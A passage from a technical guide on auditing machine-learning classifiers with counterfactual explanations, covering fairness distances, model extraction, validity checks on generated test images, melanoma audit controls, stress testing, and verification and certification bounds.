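An input can also have more than one closest counterfactual. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, show that this can happen even with a linear classifier if the distance is the sum of the changes. If the lender gave savings and income the same weight, taking £20,000 from the applicant's savings, £20,000 from her income or £10,000 from each would be changes of the same size. One auditor could then report that the decision depended on savings and another that it depended on income, and both would have found a closest counterfactual.

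Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a 65-year-old whose loan application a bank's model rejects. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. In their example, age had the most influence on the decision, and the change in age was the closest counterfactual. If the bank told him only about the debt and income, its explanation would be true, but he would not learn that his age had counted against him. They point out that a complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision.

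If two counterfactuals are almost equally close, a search with random starting points may return either one. The auditor would be safer keeping every counterfactual whose distance is within, say, 10% of the smallest she found, and reporting how much they differ.

### Reading many counterfactuals together

The simplest summary is a count of how often each feature changes, but it is easy to misread. If the auditor measures distance by adding up the changes, the closest counterfactual for every applicant to the original lender changes only income, even though savings have three-quarters as much weight as income. If she first divides savings by 2 and income by 0.5, as in the earlier example, every closest counterfactual changes only savings. The count therefore shows which feature gives the shortest route across the boundary under the chosen distance. She would need further evidence to call that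 feature the most important.

*GLOBE-CE* (2023) looks for one direction that changes the output for a group of inputs, but lets the size of the step vary between inputs. Suppose three approved applicants are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5 away from the original lender's boundary. A fixed step of 1 towards it would get the first two rejected but not the third, and would move the first much further than necessary. With variable steps, the auditor can use the same direction for all three and still record who is closest to rejection.

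A single direction can't describe the boundary for the lender who ignores savings above £20,000. For applicants with much more than that, the smallest change that leads to rejection is a fall in income alone, while for many others it is a fall in both income and savings. *Unifying Perspectives* (2024) describes a method that automatically sorts inputs into groups and finds a direction for each, with a penalty that keeps the number of groups small. It should find the two flat parts of this lender's boundary. An auditor could use the groups to tell whether a hundred findings came from one defect or several, but would still have to look at examples from each group to see what they had in common.

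Auditors can also choose the direction of change first and then measure how the classifier's output responds. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues did this in 2019 with a smile detector, using a generator to vary attributes of a face, such as hair. Hair has nothing to do with whether someone is smiling, so a consistent response would suggest that the classifier had learned an irrelevant association, provided the generator hadn't altered the mouth too.

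This kind of average describes how much the score changes, but the auditor also needs to know the faces' original scores. If a change of hair raises the smile score by 0.05, it changes the label only for faces that scored no more than 0.05 below the threshold. The same bias could therefore change very few labels in a collection of broad grins and blank stares, but many in a collection of faint smiles.

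### What unequal distances prove

One way to compare groups is by their average distance to the boundary. In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta et al. (2019) use this distance to measure how hard it would be for rejected people to get a better decision, and they train classifiers to make the averages more equal. CERTIFAI's burden score is based on the same idea.

A long distance is bad for people the lender has rejected, because they would have to change more to be approved. In an audit that starts from correct decisions, a short distance is the problem, because a small disturbance is enough to cause an error. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses distance in this second sense and reports that many state-of-the-art deep networks are less robust for some parts of a dataset than for others. The exact distance is hard to measure in these networks, so the researchers estimated it,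 partly with adversarial attacks. An estimated difference between two groups could therefore mean that the attack worked better on one of them.

Unequal distances from the decision boundary don't prove that a classifier's predictions are unfair. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two groups that have the same average income, but incomes vary twice as much in the second group. A credit card company approves everyone whose income is above the average, which is the right decision for every applicant. Both groups have the same approval rate and no errors. But rejected applicants in the second group fall short by an average of 1.6 standard deviations of the first group's income, compared with 0.8 in the first group.

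Equal distances don't prove that the predictions are fair either, since two groups can have the same average distance and very different rejection rates. The average can also improve when a group's treatment gets worse. Suppose a lender rejects three women, each at a distance of 1 from the boundary, and then tightens its rules for women so that it also rejects two who had narrowly qualified. If the first three are still at a distance of 1 and the other two are at 0.1, the average distance for rejected women falls from 1 to 0.64. The auditor should report each group's rejection rate next to its average distance.

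*FACEGroup* (2024) warns that an average for a whole group can also hide differences within it. If rejected younger women are 0.5 away from approval and an equal number of rejected older women are 1.5 away, the average for women is 1. If the average for men is also 1, comparing the two averages would not show that older women are further from approval. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) addresses this by comparing protected groups within smaller subpopulations.

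Von Kügelgen and colleagues think that unequal distances can be unfair even if the predictions are not, because members of one group have to work harder for the same result. But a plain distance may be a poor measure of that work. A rejected applicant at (0.2, 0.4) has £4,000 in savings and an income of £8,000. If only her income changes, she needs a raise of £14,000. If she would save half of any raise, about £10,200 is enough, because her savings go up too. Someone with the same savings and income, and so the same distance, might have relatives to support, save none of the raise and need the full £14,000.

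*Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) notes that making the distances equal may not be enough, because people may also differ in how easily they can get any raise.

None of this matters to an auditor who only wants to know how much disturbance a classifier can withstand. But she still needs to find the source of any difference between groups, which could be the data, the classifier or the search. CERTIFAI's second search, which lets race change, is one way to check whether the classifier uses recorded race, though it can't rule out that the classifier uses a proxy such as postcode.

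### Do counterfactuals explain anything?

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue that even a correct counterfactual is a poor explanation. In their example, a bank's model rejects a loan application from Mr Jones, who earns $32,000. The counterfactual is that he would have got the loan if he earned $35,000. This could be true whether the model ignores his salary until it reaches $35,000 or responds to every extra dollar. He might also need only $34,000 if he enrolled on an MBA. Mr Jones can't tell from the counterfactual which of these possibilities hold, or how important his salary is compared with anything else.

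They draw on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of explanation, in which explaining an event requires a general relationship between causes and effects as well as particular counterfactuals. They point out that physicists wouldn't accept a list of counterfactuals in place of an equation. They therefore want an equation that describes how the model behaves around Mr Jones, and counterfactuals that the equation supports.

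CLEAR, one of the recommended methods, produces both counterfactuals and an equation that approximates the model. It varies the features of an input, records the model's outputs, and fits the equation to these results and the counterfactuals. It then reports how far the equation's predictions are from the model's outputs. In an example from the Adult data, the model gave a score of 0.57 when someone's marital status was changed to married, while the equation predicted 0.61.

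A counterfactual often shows enough about the decision boundary for an audit, even though, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept, it isn't the direct reason for a decision. If a slightly darker photograph turns a correct melanoma diagnosis into an all-clear, the clinic has a problem whether or not anyone can write down the boundary's equation.

The objection is much stronger once the auditor wants to generalize. If the bank's model has a sudden jump at $35,000, every applicant just below that figure is close to a different decision. If the model combines salary with education, the salary at which the decision changes varies from person to person. She can't tell which is true from Mr Jones's counterfactual, but she can learn a good deal with about a dozen queries by raising his salary in steps of $500, recording the score each time, and then repeating this with an MBA. An equation may be more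 convenient, but it is an approximation, and a smooth curve fitted around a sudden jump would wrongly suggest a gradual rise. White and d'Avila Garcez are right to want the size of the equation's error reported with it.

### Rebuilding the classifier

The more counterfactuals reveal about the boundary, the easier it becomes for an outsider to copy the model. For the original lender, one counterfactual is enough. The change from (1, 1.5) to (0.52, 0.86) gives the weights as 3 and 4, and substituting the new point gives 3 × 0.52 + 4 × 0.86 = 5, so the boundary is

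3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5

In February 2026, Otto and colleagues showed that the number of counterfactuals needed to recover a linear classifier's boundary depends on how distance is measured. One exact counterfactual is enough if the distance is differentiable, meaning that it has no sharp corners, as with straight-line distance. If the distance is the sum of the changes or the largest single change, their method normally needs p + 1 counterfactuals, where p is the number of features. For a lender that uses 20 features, that is normally 21 counterfactuals instead of one.

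The extra queries are necessary because the sum of the changes hides the direction of the weights. The applicant's closest counterfactual is now (1, 0.5), and many different lines pass through that point. A second applicant at (0, 2) has her closest counterfactual at (0, 1.25). Only one line passes through both points, and it is the lender's boundary. (This example needed two queries, one fewer than the general method.)

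Otto and colleagues also consider robust counterfactuals, which keep their new output after any small disturbance. Copying a model with these takes twice as many queries, because the attacker needs an ordinary query to go with each counterfactual. All these results assume that the features can take any value and that the counterfactuals are exactly the closest ones. A lender that offers applicants a short list of realistic changes satisfies neither assumption, so copying its model this way would probably take more work.

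More complicated models can also be copied. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows how to reconstruct decision trees and random forests from closest counterfactuals, so that the copy gives the same output as the original for every input. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) surveys 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, a copy trained on the answers to 1,000 queries agreed with the original model on about 93% of cases in the Adult dataset.

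Dissanayake and Dutta improve on that attack by training the copy to treat counterfactuals as points close to the boundary. If an attacker treats them as ordinary approved applicants, the copy tends to put its boundary too far toward the rejected applicants, although the real boundary is right next to the counterfactuals. Their method made the copies more accurate on four datasets, including Adult, even though the system gave counterfactuals only to rejected applicants, as a real lender might.

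An outside auditor could use the same technique on a model she can query only a limited number of times. She could build a copy of the model and search it freely, with full access to its gradients. She would then have to test each of the most harmful counterfactuals on the real model, because a copy that agrees with the original on 93% of cases is likely to make most of its errors near the boundary, where counterfactuals lie.

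Publishing the findings creates separate risks. Oksuz and colleagues report that releasing several varied counterfactuals for each input makes a model easier to copy, but the auditor has reasons to report more than one. Counterfactuals can also reveal whose records were in the training data. In a test on a model trained on home-equity credit records, an attack that used the distance from each record to its counterfactual identified about 5% of the people whose records the developer had used, and wrongly flagged 1% of those whose records it hadn't. In several other settings, the same kind of attack did little better than guessing. An auditor could reduce both risks by giving the full list of counterfactuals to the developer and publishing only group results and a few examples, but outsiders would then find it harder to check her work.

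## Whether the failures found are real

An audit can report a failure that isn't real. Suppose it finds that a skin-lesion classifier labeled a melanoma benign after a small edit to the photograph. The edit may have removed the signs of melanoma, so that "benign" became the right answer. It may have changed the color of the skin as well as the lighting, so that the auditor attributes the error to the wrong change. Or it may have produced a picture that no clinic's camera would take. The auditor needs a separate check for each of these problems.

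### Did the correct answer change?

Image generators often change what a picture shows, so a classifier's apparent mistake may not be a real one. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compares three types of generator in a search for images that mislead a classifier. Two people looked at each image and said what it showed, if anything. In one test, a diffusion model altered 95 pictures of house numbers until the classifier misread every one. Both judges saw a house number in only 22 of the results, and only 4 of those still showed the original digit, so the other 91 gave no clear evidence of a fault.

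The same type of generator, using smaller steps, did much better with photographs of pizzas. Starting from 73 pictures, it misled the classifier in 71 cases, and 65 of the results still looked like pizzas to the judges. Counting only changed outputs would have made the house-number search look slightly more successful.

Newer methods seem to preserve the correct answer more often, though the evidence is thin. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), people judged that 79% of the images from one new method still showed the original object, compared with 29% and 46% for two earlier methods. Only 20 people gave valid responses, their agreement was no better than fair, and the 46% comes from four images. Keeping the generator closer to typical images also helps, up to a point. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), people accepted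 44% of the misleading handwritten digits from an unrestricted generator, 80% with a moderate restriction and 68% with a slightly tighter one.

The wording of the question probably matters too. The people who checked the handwritten digits were asked a yes-or-no question, whether each image was a valid example of a given class, which may make a yes more likely. Those who checked the house numbers had to name the digit. An auditor would do better to ask people what they see, let them say they are unsure, and hide the classifier's answer.

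Software that checks whether an image resembles the training data can't replace these judgments. A 3 that a generator has turned into a perfect 8 closely resembles the training data, but its original label is now wrong. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), which compares such software with human assessors, treats whether an image keeps its correct label as a separate question.

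### Using a verifier in reverse

A model could shortlist cases for people to judge. Friedbaum and colleagues built such a model for a different purpose, to discard advice to applicants that would only fool the classifier.

They train this model, the verifier, on pairs of records. It estimates V, the probability that two records belong to the same class. The original classifier implies an estimate of its own, because it gives each record a probability of belonging to each class. The check is the gap between the two estimates:

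Δ(x, x′) = |V(x, x′) − Σ pᵢ(x) · pᵢ(x′)|

where pᵢ(x) is the classifier's probability that x belongs to class i.

Suppose the classifier gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying and, after an edit, a 20% chance. Its implied probability that both versions belong to the same class is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If the verifier's estimate of that probability is 0.30, the two estimates are close, and the edit probably changed the applicant's actual chance of repaying. If the verifier's estimate is 0.85, the gap is 0.59, and the edit probably changed only the classifier's prediction. An edit designed to fool the classifier shouldn't also fool the verifier, because the verifier learned a different task.

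To decide how large a gap is too large, Friedbaum and colleagues measure it for many pairs of real records from different classes. They set the threshold so that 10% of those pairs exceed it, accepting that this will reject about 10% of good advice.

The check removed far more than that. On the Adult census data, the original method of Wachter and colleagues appeared to bring 71% of people close to the target with changes equivalent to no more than 12 years of education, but verification reduced that share to 44%. For the method that Friedbaum and colleagues propose, the share fell from 76% to 62%. The verifier also removed every adversarial example from a well-known attack. This result may overstate how well the verifier works, because the attack could produce impossible records, such as someone partly in one job category and partly in another, and the verifier may have rejected the examples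 for that reason.

An auditor would keep the counterfactuals that Friedbaum and colleagues discard, in which the classifier's answer changed but the verifier still put both versions in the same class. She should also drop the absolute value from the formula, because the sign distinguishes two kinds of failure. A large positive gap suggests that the classifier changed its answer when it shouldn't have, while a large negative gap suggests that the correct answer changed but the classifier's didn't.

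In this use, the 10% threshold is instead the share of real changes in the correct answer that the auditor would wrongly report as failures. The true share could be higher, because two randomly chosen records usually differ in many ways, while a counterfactual differs from its original in only a few. The verifier may too often put such similar records in the same class. The auditor could test this by measuring the gap on pairs of real records that are very similar but have different outcomes.

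The check is also uninformative for inputs near the boundary, which tend to have the smallest counterfactuals. If the classifier gives an applicant a 50% chance of repaying, the sum is 0.5 whatever score the edited version gets, so the gap depends only on the verifier. Friedbaum and colleagues didn't test their check in reverse, and it would be safest to use it only to choose which cases people review first.

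### Did the edit change something else?

Even if the correct answer stayed the same, the auditor may be wrong about why the output changed, because a diffusion model can alter features the auditor didn't mean to change. At each step, many of these models make one prediction that uses a description of the desired picture and another that ignores it, then exaggerate the difference. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that a single setting controls the exaggeration for the whole description. If the description is "female, with fluid around the lungs" and the auditor has changed only the fluid, the generator may exaggerate the female features too. Giving each group of attributes its own setting reduced these unintended changes, but someone has to choose the groups in advance.

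An auditor can measure side effects with a separate classifier that recognizes many features. Zhou (2026) does this in *Beyond Target Scores* for chest X-rays edited to show fluid around the lungs. A radiology classifier scores 14 other findings, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, and the drift for each is the average change in its score over the course of the edit. With an ordinary diffusion editor, the median drift was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Zhou limited how far the other scores could move, the median drift fell to 0.20, and the fluid score still rose almost as steadily.

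The same classifier guided the edits and measured the drift, so 0.20 is probably too optimistic. As a more independent check, two radiology trainees ranked the images by severity. Their ranking agreed better with the intended order for the limited editor (rank correlation 0.61) than for the ordinary one (0.47).

### Testing the audit on classifiers with known answers

To check whether an audit's conclusions are right, the auditor needs some classifiers whose behavior she already knows, because measuring drift doesn't test the conclusions. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built several such classifiers in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*.

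The first step was to train a diffusion model on dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. The model has a setting for each of seven features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular pigmentation, visible blood vessels or a blue-whitish veil. Raising one setting from 0 to 1 should add that feature and change nothing else. At first, roughly 80% of the sample images checked had colors outside the range that covers 99% of real images. Correcting the random noise the model starts from reduced this to between 7% and 13%.

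A second model, trained on experts' labels, measured the effects of each knob. Four knobs each raised their own feature more than any other knob did, but even these had large side effects. The pigmentation knob increased measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the measured veil by 7.2.

Rahman and colleagues next ran the audit on positive controls, which are classifiers trained to detect a single feature. A working audit should find that this feature's knob has the largest effect. They set the rule for passing before they ran the audit, and the audit failed. It identified the right feature for the pigmentation control but not for the veil control.

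The veil control was badly designed. Its classifier was trained to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil scores from the quarter with the lowest, but veils are so rare that only 41 of 33,126 images scored 0.5 or more. The two quarters barely differed in the veil and differed much more in blood vessels and pigment network, so the classifier had probably learned to recognize those instead. In the audit, it responded about four times as strongly to the blood-vessel knob as to the veil knob. TCAV, a rival method that looks for a direction in the classifier's internal activity corresponding to each feature, passed this faulty control, but it had learned its veil direction from the same misleading scores.

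In their second attempt, Rahman and colleagues paired each image that had a strong feature with one that had the same diagnosis and was similar in the other six features. They trained four of these matched controls for each of the four better knobs. The audit identified the right feature in all 16, and TCAV identified it in 11.

The same model had supplied the labels for these controls and for the generator's training, so its mistakes could have affected both the controls and the knobs. Rahman and colleagues therefore repeated the test with labels from the second model. The audit passed all 12 controls for pigment network, blood vessels and pigmentation. They had too few matched images to test the fourth feature, regression (areas where the lesion has faded).

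The audit detected what it should have for three features, and probably for a fourth. The 28 passes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the four controls in each group were trained on the same pairs of images. Both labelling models were also trained on the same expert-labelled collection.

The audit also gave positive results where there was little to find. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, so they could learn nothing about melanoma. Of the tests on these classifiers, 13% were positive and statistically significant, and the passing rule would have accepted 4 of the 18 as pigmentation detectors. A better measure takes the effect of the target knob, subtracts the largest effect of any other knob, and divides by the normal spread of the classifier's scores. On this measure, 23 of the 24 matched controls for pigment network, blood vessels and pigmentation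 scored higher than every shuffled classifier. The measure didn't work for regression. Rahman and colleagues chose it after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

When researchers audited real melanoma classifiers, the pigmentation knob raised the melanoma score in all 21 that they had trained on two large collections. The blood-vessel knob had little effect on the six they examined most closely, but a further analysis suggested that the added vessels raised the scores and the knob's side effects lowered them again. An auditor who relied on the knob would have concluded that blood vessels had little effect on these classifiers' scores.

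No dermatologist checked the edited images, and the study averaged over many edits instead of searching for the most harmful one. Anyone running a worst-case audit should therefore run the same search on matched controls and shuffled classifiers.

### Would the input ever occur?

Researchers disagree about whether an audit needs realistic images, but a hospital about to replace its scanner wants to know how its classifier will perform on real images from the new one. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated images can predict that performance in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*.

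Stammel and colleagues used classifiers with three architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16). Some detected pneumonia on chest X-rays and were trained on images from only one make of scanner, one recorded sex, or one combination of the two. Others graded breast density on mammograms and were trained on images from one type of scanner. The team then measured how each classifier's performance changed on real images from scanners or patients not represented in its training data.

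Their generator predicts this change by converting an X-ray into a code, replacing the recorded scanner or sex, and rebuilding the image from the same code to preserve the patient's anatomy. For comparison, they applied fixed changes in brightness, contrast, gamma (which mostly affects the midtones), sharpness and blur.

| Change | Correlation with real results, generated images | Correlation, best simple change | Generated images got the direction right |
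|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chest X-ray, recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Chest X-ray, both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammogram, scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

Classifiers performed worse on chest X-rays when moved to Philips scanners. The generated images predicted the change in average precision with an average error of 0.017, compared with 0.045 for simple changes to brightness and 0.042 for simple changes to contrast. Average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when sick patients rank above healthy ones. Performance improved on the other make, IDC, and the generated images showed this improvement but the simple changes didn't.

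The results for mammograms were weaker. For one of the three new scanners, the generated images were nearly as far off as images with simple brightness and contrast changes, and for another they were slightly further off. The comparison also depends on how strong those changes are. Stammel and colleagues used one strength throughout and accept that the best strength probably varies.

The correlation of 0.93 is less informative than it looks. Suppose all nine classifiers that moved to Philips scanners got worse and all nine that moved to IDC scanners got better. A method that predicted only this, and otherwise ranked the classifiers at random, would have a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.53. The rank correlation for the generated images was 0.49. The images may therefore predict well which scanner will lower performance, but not which classifier will perform best on it. The rank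 correlations were higher for recorded sex (0.70) and for both changes together (0.83), so this weakness may be specific to scanners.

The generator was trained on images from the new scanners, though it didn't need labels showing which patients had pneumonia. It is therefore useful only to a hospital that already has many images from the scanner but few diagnoses to go with them.

These results are also averages over hundreds or thousands of images, so they don't show that any particular image is realistic. An auditor who finds a harmful image should also test the classifier on similar real images, as Augustin and colleagues did.

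With tabular data, the auditor also needs to know how the changed record could have arisen, because the correct answer may depend on it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. A subscriber's recorded listening might fall to zero because she has lost interest, which makes her more likely to leave, or because the software failed to match her to her listening history, which is unrelated to her plans. The record is the same in both cases, but a prediction that she will leave is a mistake only if the software failed.

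Assuming the wrong cause can be worse than ignoring the change. Leest and colleagues tested a method that assumes the subscribers themselves have changed. When they had, it estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, to within about 0.01. When the real cause was a matching failure, its estimate was off by 0.16, while an estimate that assumed no change would have been off by only 0.09. An auditor who reports a harmful change to a record should therefore name the event that would cause it. She can often learn how common the event is from the company's logs, which may record failed matches and missing values.

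### Mistakes in the audit's own code

All these checks assume that the audit's software works. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, edited questions from five safety benchmarks, gave them to two language models, and recorded everything that went wrong with their own code. They describe five types of mistake, each of which can produce a believable number. Three apply to almost any classifier.

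An edit may never reach the model. On two benchmarks, changing the labels of the answer options had no effect on any question because the scoring program built its own version of the text. Similarly, if an auditor edited a field on a loan form that the lender's software drops before scoring, the classifier would look perfectly stable. To rule this out, the auditor has to compare the original and edited inputs as the classifier receives them, after all processing.

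Another problem is statistical. If the auditor estimates uncertainty by resampling the original and edited inputs separately, the margin of error will be wrong. She should resample each edited input together with its original. Li and colleagues have no clean before-and-after comparison for this mistake, but the reasoning applies to any audit that compares pairs.

The third is using the same measure for edits that should change the answer and edits that shouldn't. When Li and colleagues swapped the demographic groups in a test for bias, one model's answers didn't change. The model may have been perfectly fair, but it may also have been guessing, since it got only 34% of these three-option questions right. A skin-lesion classifier that called everything benign would be just as stable, so the auditor should report accuracy on the original inputs next to the results for the edited ones.

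A fourth type, scoring that doesn't follow the benchmark's rules, applies in part to classifier audits. In one case, the program counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer on a test of stereotypes, so a score of 0.99 wrongly looked like excellent fairness. An auditor could make the same mistake by confusing the codes for "benign" and "malignant". In another case, the program read only the model's 50 most likely next words, which usually included neither of the two possible answers, so it used a default. Li and colleagues had introduced this bug while fixing an earlier one. A similar problem could occur with an image classifier that returns only its top few classes.

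The remaining type of false failure matters only if the classifier is a language model that answers in sentences rather than returning a score or a fixed label. One scoring program could extract an answer from just 44% of a model's replies and marked the rest wrong, so edits that changed the style of the reply seemed to change the model's judgment.

This is one team's experience with two models, and Li and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete. They set six conditions for treating a result as confirmed. None of their ten results met all six, and none could have, because the team hadn't yet put two of the conditions into practice.

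### What to report with each counterfactual

A reader can't judge a counterfactual from the two images and the change in output alone. The auditor should add the results of the checks, as in this invented entry for a photograph of a melanoma that a generator has darkened:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Both images, as the classifier received them | Original and edited versions, after resizing |
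| Melanoma scores and threshold | 0.71 for the original, 0.70 when the generator rebuilt it without edits, 0.38 after darkening; the threshold is 0.50 |
| Correct answer after the edit | Three dermatologists, who hadn't seen the scores: two said melanoma, one was unsure |
| Other changes | Redness rose slightly; border and pigmentation stayed within limits set beforehand |
| How it could arise | A dim examination room; 12 of the clinic's last 4,000 photographs were at least as dark |
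| How the auditor found it | The most harmful of 2,000 edits to this photograph |
| The same search on other classifiers | Found the known fault in 7 of 8 matched controls, and reported it in 1 of 18 shuffled classifiers |

The auditor should record in the entry how many edits she tried, because the worst of 2,000 edits is more likely to be a fluke of the generator than one she chose in advance would be. If she skipped a check, she should write "not checked" rather than leave out the row. Li and colleagues would also have her publish a log of the bugs she found in her own software, with the result before and after each fix.

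## What it means when the search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor tries 2,000 edits to a photograph of a melanoma, and the classifier labels every edited version a melanoma. She has learned that those 2,000 edits don't change the label, but another edit still might.

Once an auditor has confirmed a harmful counterfactual, it sets a lower limit on the worst-case harm. If a missed cancer has a harm score of 10, one confirmed missed cancer proves that the worst case is at least 10. Proving that the worst case is at most some figure, which computer scientists call verification, requires an argument that covers every allowed change, including those the auditor never tried.

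For the lender that scores applicants with 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, one calculation is enough to show whether any allowed change would get an applicant rejected. The applicant with £20,000 in savings and an income of £30,000 has a score of 4. If her savings and her income can each fall by up to £10,000, or 0.5 in the lender's units, her score falls by at most 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the lender approves her in every case. If each can fall by £12,000, her score can fall by 4.2, which is enough to get her rejected.

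A program can try to prove that no harmful change exists for a neural network by calculating, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit could take. This method, called interval bound propagation, often gives ranges that are too wide because it ignores that different units depend on the same input. If two units both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method only shows that it lies between −1 and 1. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that a harmful change exists. If the search finds no failure and the program can't rule one out, the auditor should report the result as undecided.

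An auditor who finds no failures by random testing has evidence that they are rare, but not proof that there are none. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that if a share ε of test inputs cause a failure, she needs at least ln(1/η)/ε random queries to find one with probability 1 − η. If 1 input in 10,000 causes a failure, a 95% chance of finding one takes about 30,000 queries. A directed search usually does better, because she can use the classifier's scores to choose the next input. But Srivastava also constructs models whose failures follow no pattern an auditor could detect, so each new query has the same small chance of finding one, however she chooses it. Ordinary classifiers are probably easier to search, but an outsider can't be sure.

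### Comparing the classifier with a trusted model

An auditor can get an upper limit by comparing the classifier with a model that people already trust. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the maximum deviation as the largest value of

D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

where f is the classifier, f₀ is the trusted reference model, and D measures how far apart their outputs are. C is the certification set, which should contain every input that the classifier might conceivably receive, however unlikely. A body temperature of 27°C belongs in it, for example, because a patient with severe hypothermia could have one. If the maximum deviation is 0.2 and the reference gives an applicant a 90% chance of approval, the classifier must give her at least 70%.

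The difficulty of the calculation depends on the type of model. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups called leaves and gives every input in a leaf the same output. If the classifier and the reference are both trees, with 10 and 8 leaves, there are at most 80 combinations to compare, and the exact answer is the largest difference among the combinations that can occur. In an additive model, the score is the sum of separate contributions from each feature (a linear model is the simplest kind). If the reference is a tree, the program finds the highest and lowest contribution each feature can make within each leaf, then adds up the highest contributions and the lowest contributions separately.

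A random forest averages many trees, and there are usually too many combinations to check. The program can stop at any time with a lower limit from the combinations it has checked and an upper limit that covers the rest. Wei and colleagues set a two-hour time limit. They left methods designed for neural networks to future work.

One test used US mortgage applications from 2018, with an eight-leaf tree as the reference and a slightly more accurate additive model as the classifier. Some of the largest disagreements involved applicants with a debt-to-income ratio above 52%. The tree gave these applicants a low chance of approval, and a lender might well agree, but the additive model gave them a much higher chance, largely because they had asked for preapproval.

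The opposite disagreement occurred in a leaf where the tree gave everyone a 65% chance. The additive model gave much lower chances to people in that leaf who had low incomes and wanted to borrow the full value of a cheap house, which seems more sensible. A large deviation is therefore a reason to investigate, and Wei and colleagues warn against treating it as just a score to minimize. On the Adult census data, a large deviation led them to a narrow range of capital losses, $1,598 to $1,759, for which an additive model gave oddly low scores.

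A small deviation doesn't rule out mistakes that both models make. The certification set may also include impossible people, such as male wives in the census data, which can make the upper limit higher than it needs to be.

*Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) lists work from 2020 to 2025 on differential verification, which bounds the difference between any two fixed neural networks. It also lists two "certified upgrade" methods from 2026, which give statistical evidence that a replacement model is no worse than the original. Covering a large certification set may still be hard. When Wei and colleagues reviewed verification methods for single networks, researchers had mostly tested them on very small changes to each input.

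### Certifying a range of realistic changes

Proofs about small pixel changes don't help much with ordinary variation in photographs. Turning a face by five degrees, for example, can change many pixels considerably. In *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead limit changes to the code from which a generator produces a picture. In their system, AuditAI, the classifier and the generator share an encoder, a network that turns a picture into this code. The auditor chooses the part of the code that controls, say, brightness, and lets it vary by up to ε in either direction.

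A refined form of interval bound propagation then carries this range of codes through the rest of the classifier. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no code in the range can change the output. The calculation never passes through the pixels, which keeps the ranges narrower. But the developer has to build the classifier around the shared encoder and train it so that these proofs are likely to succeed, so an outside auditor can't simply apply AuditAI to a finished product.

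Bharadhwaj and colleagues report the verified error, the share of test images for which the system couldn't prove that the classifier's answer would stay correct. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, it was 2% when ε was 0.5, 12% when ε was 1 and 43% when ε was 2. These are upper limits on the worst-case error rates, which could be lower.

The proofs are useful only while the images look realistic and still show what they are meant to show. People could barely distinguish generated X-rays from real ones up to an ε of 1, but at 4 or more they guessed correctly over 70% of the time. An existing pneumonia classifier correctly labeled about 85% of the generated X-rays at an ε of 0.5 and 75% at 2. Some of its mistakes may have been on images that no longer showed the intended condition. In such cases, AuditAI could certify that a classifier's answer will stay the same when it should change.

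The guarantee also applies only to codes close to those of the images tested. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested a pneumonia classifier, trained with an ε of 1, on 5,000 X-rays from a different collection. It got about 16% of them wrong, more than its certified worst case of 12% on the original collection, although both figures varied by several points between training runs. A classifier trained to resist pixel changes got about 20% wrong.

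A search that finds nothing also doesn't rule out changes that the code doesn't describe. In a test on pictures of towers, Bharadhwaj and colleagues judged that pixel changes could still mislead the classifier on 96 of 1,000 certified images. They used a bounding method, which can fail to clear an image that is actually safe from such changes, so some of the 96 may be safe.

### A guarantee against one attack

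*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests how often one named attack succeeds, rather than trying to cover every possible change. The attack has a fixed limit on the size of the change and several settings, such as how many steps it takes. PROSAC starts by assuming that at least one setting would fool the model on more than a share α of inputs, and it certifies the model only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. Feng and colleagues set α at 10% and allow a 5% chance of certifying an unsafe model.

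The auditor runs the attack on a set of labelled images at each setting and calculates a p-value, which is small if the result would be unlikely for an unsafe model. She uses the largest p-value from any setting. Suppose the most damaging setting fools the model on 75 of 1,000 images. The p-value is about 0.01, so the model passes. If that setting fools it on 90 images instead, the p-value is about 0.43. The model fails even though 9% is below the 10% limit, because a model with a true rate just above 10% could easily have produced that result by luck.

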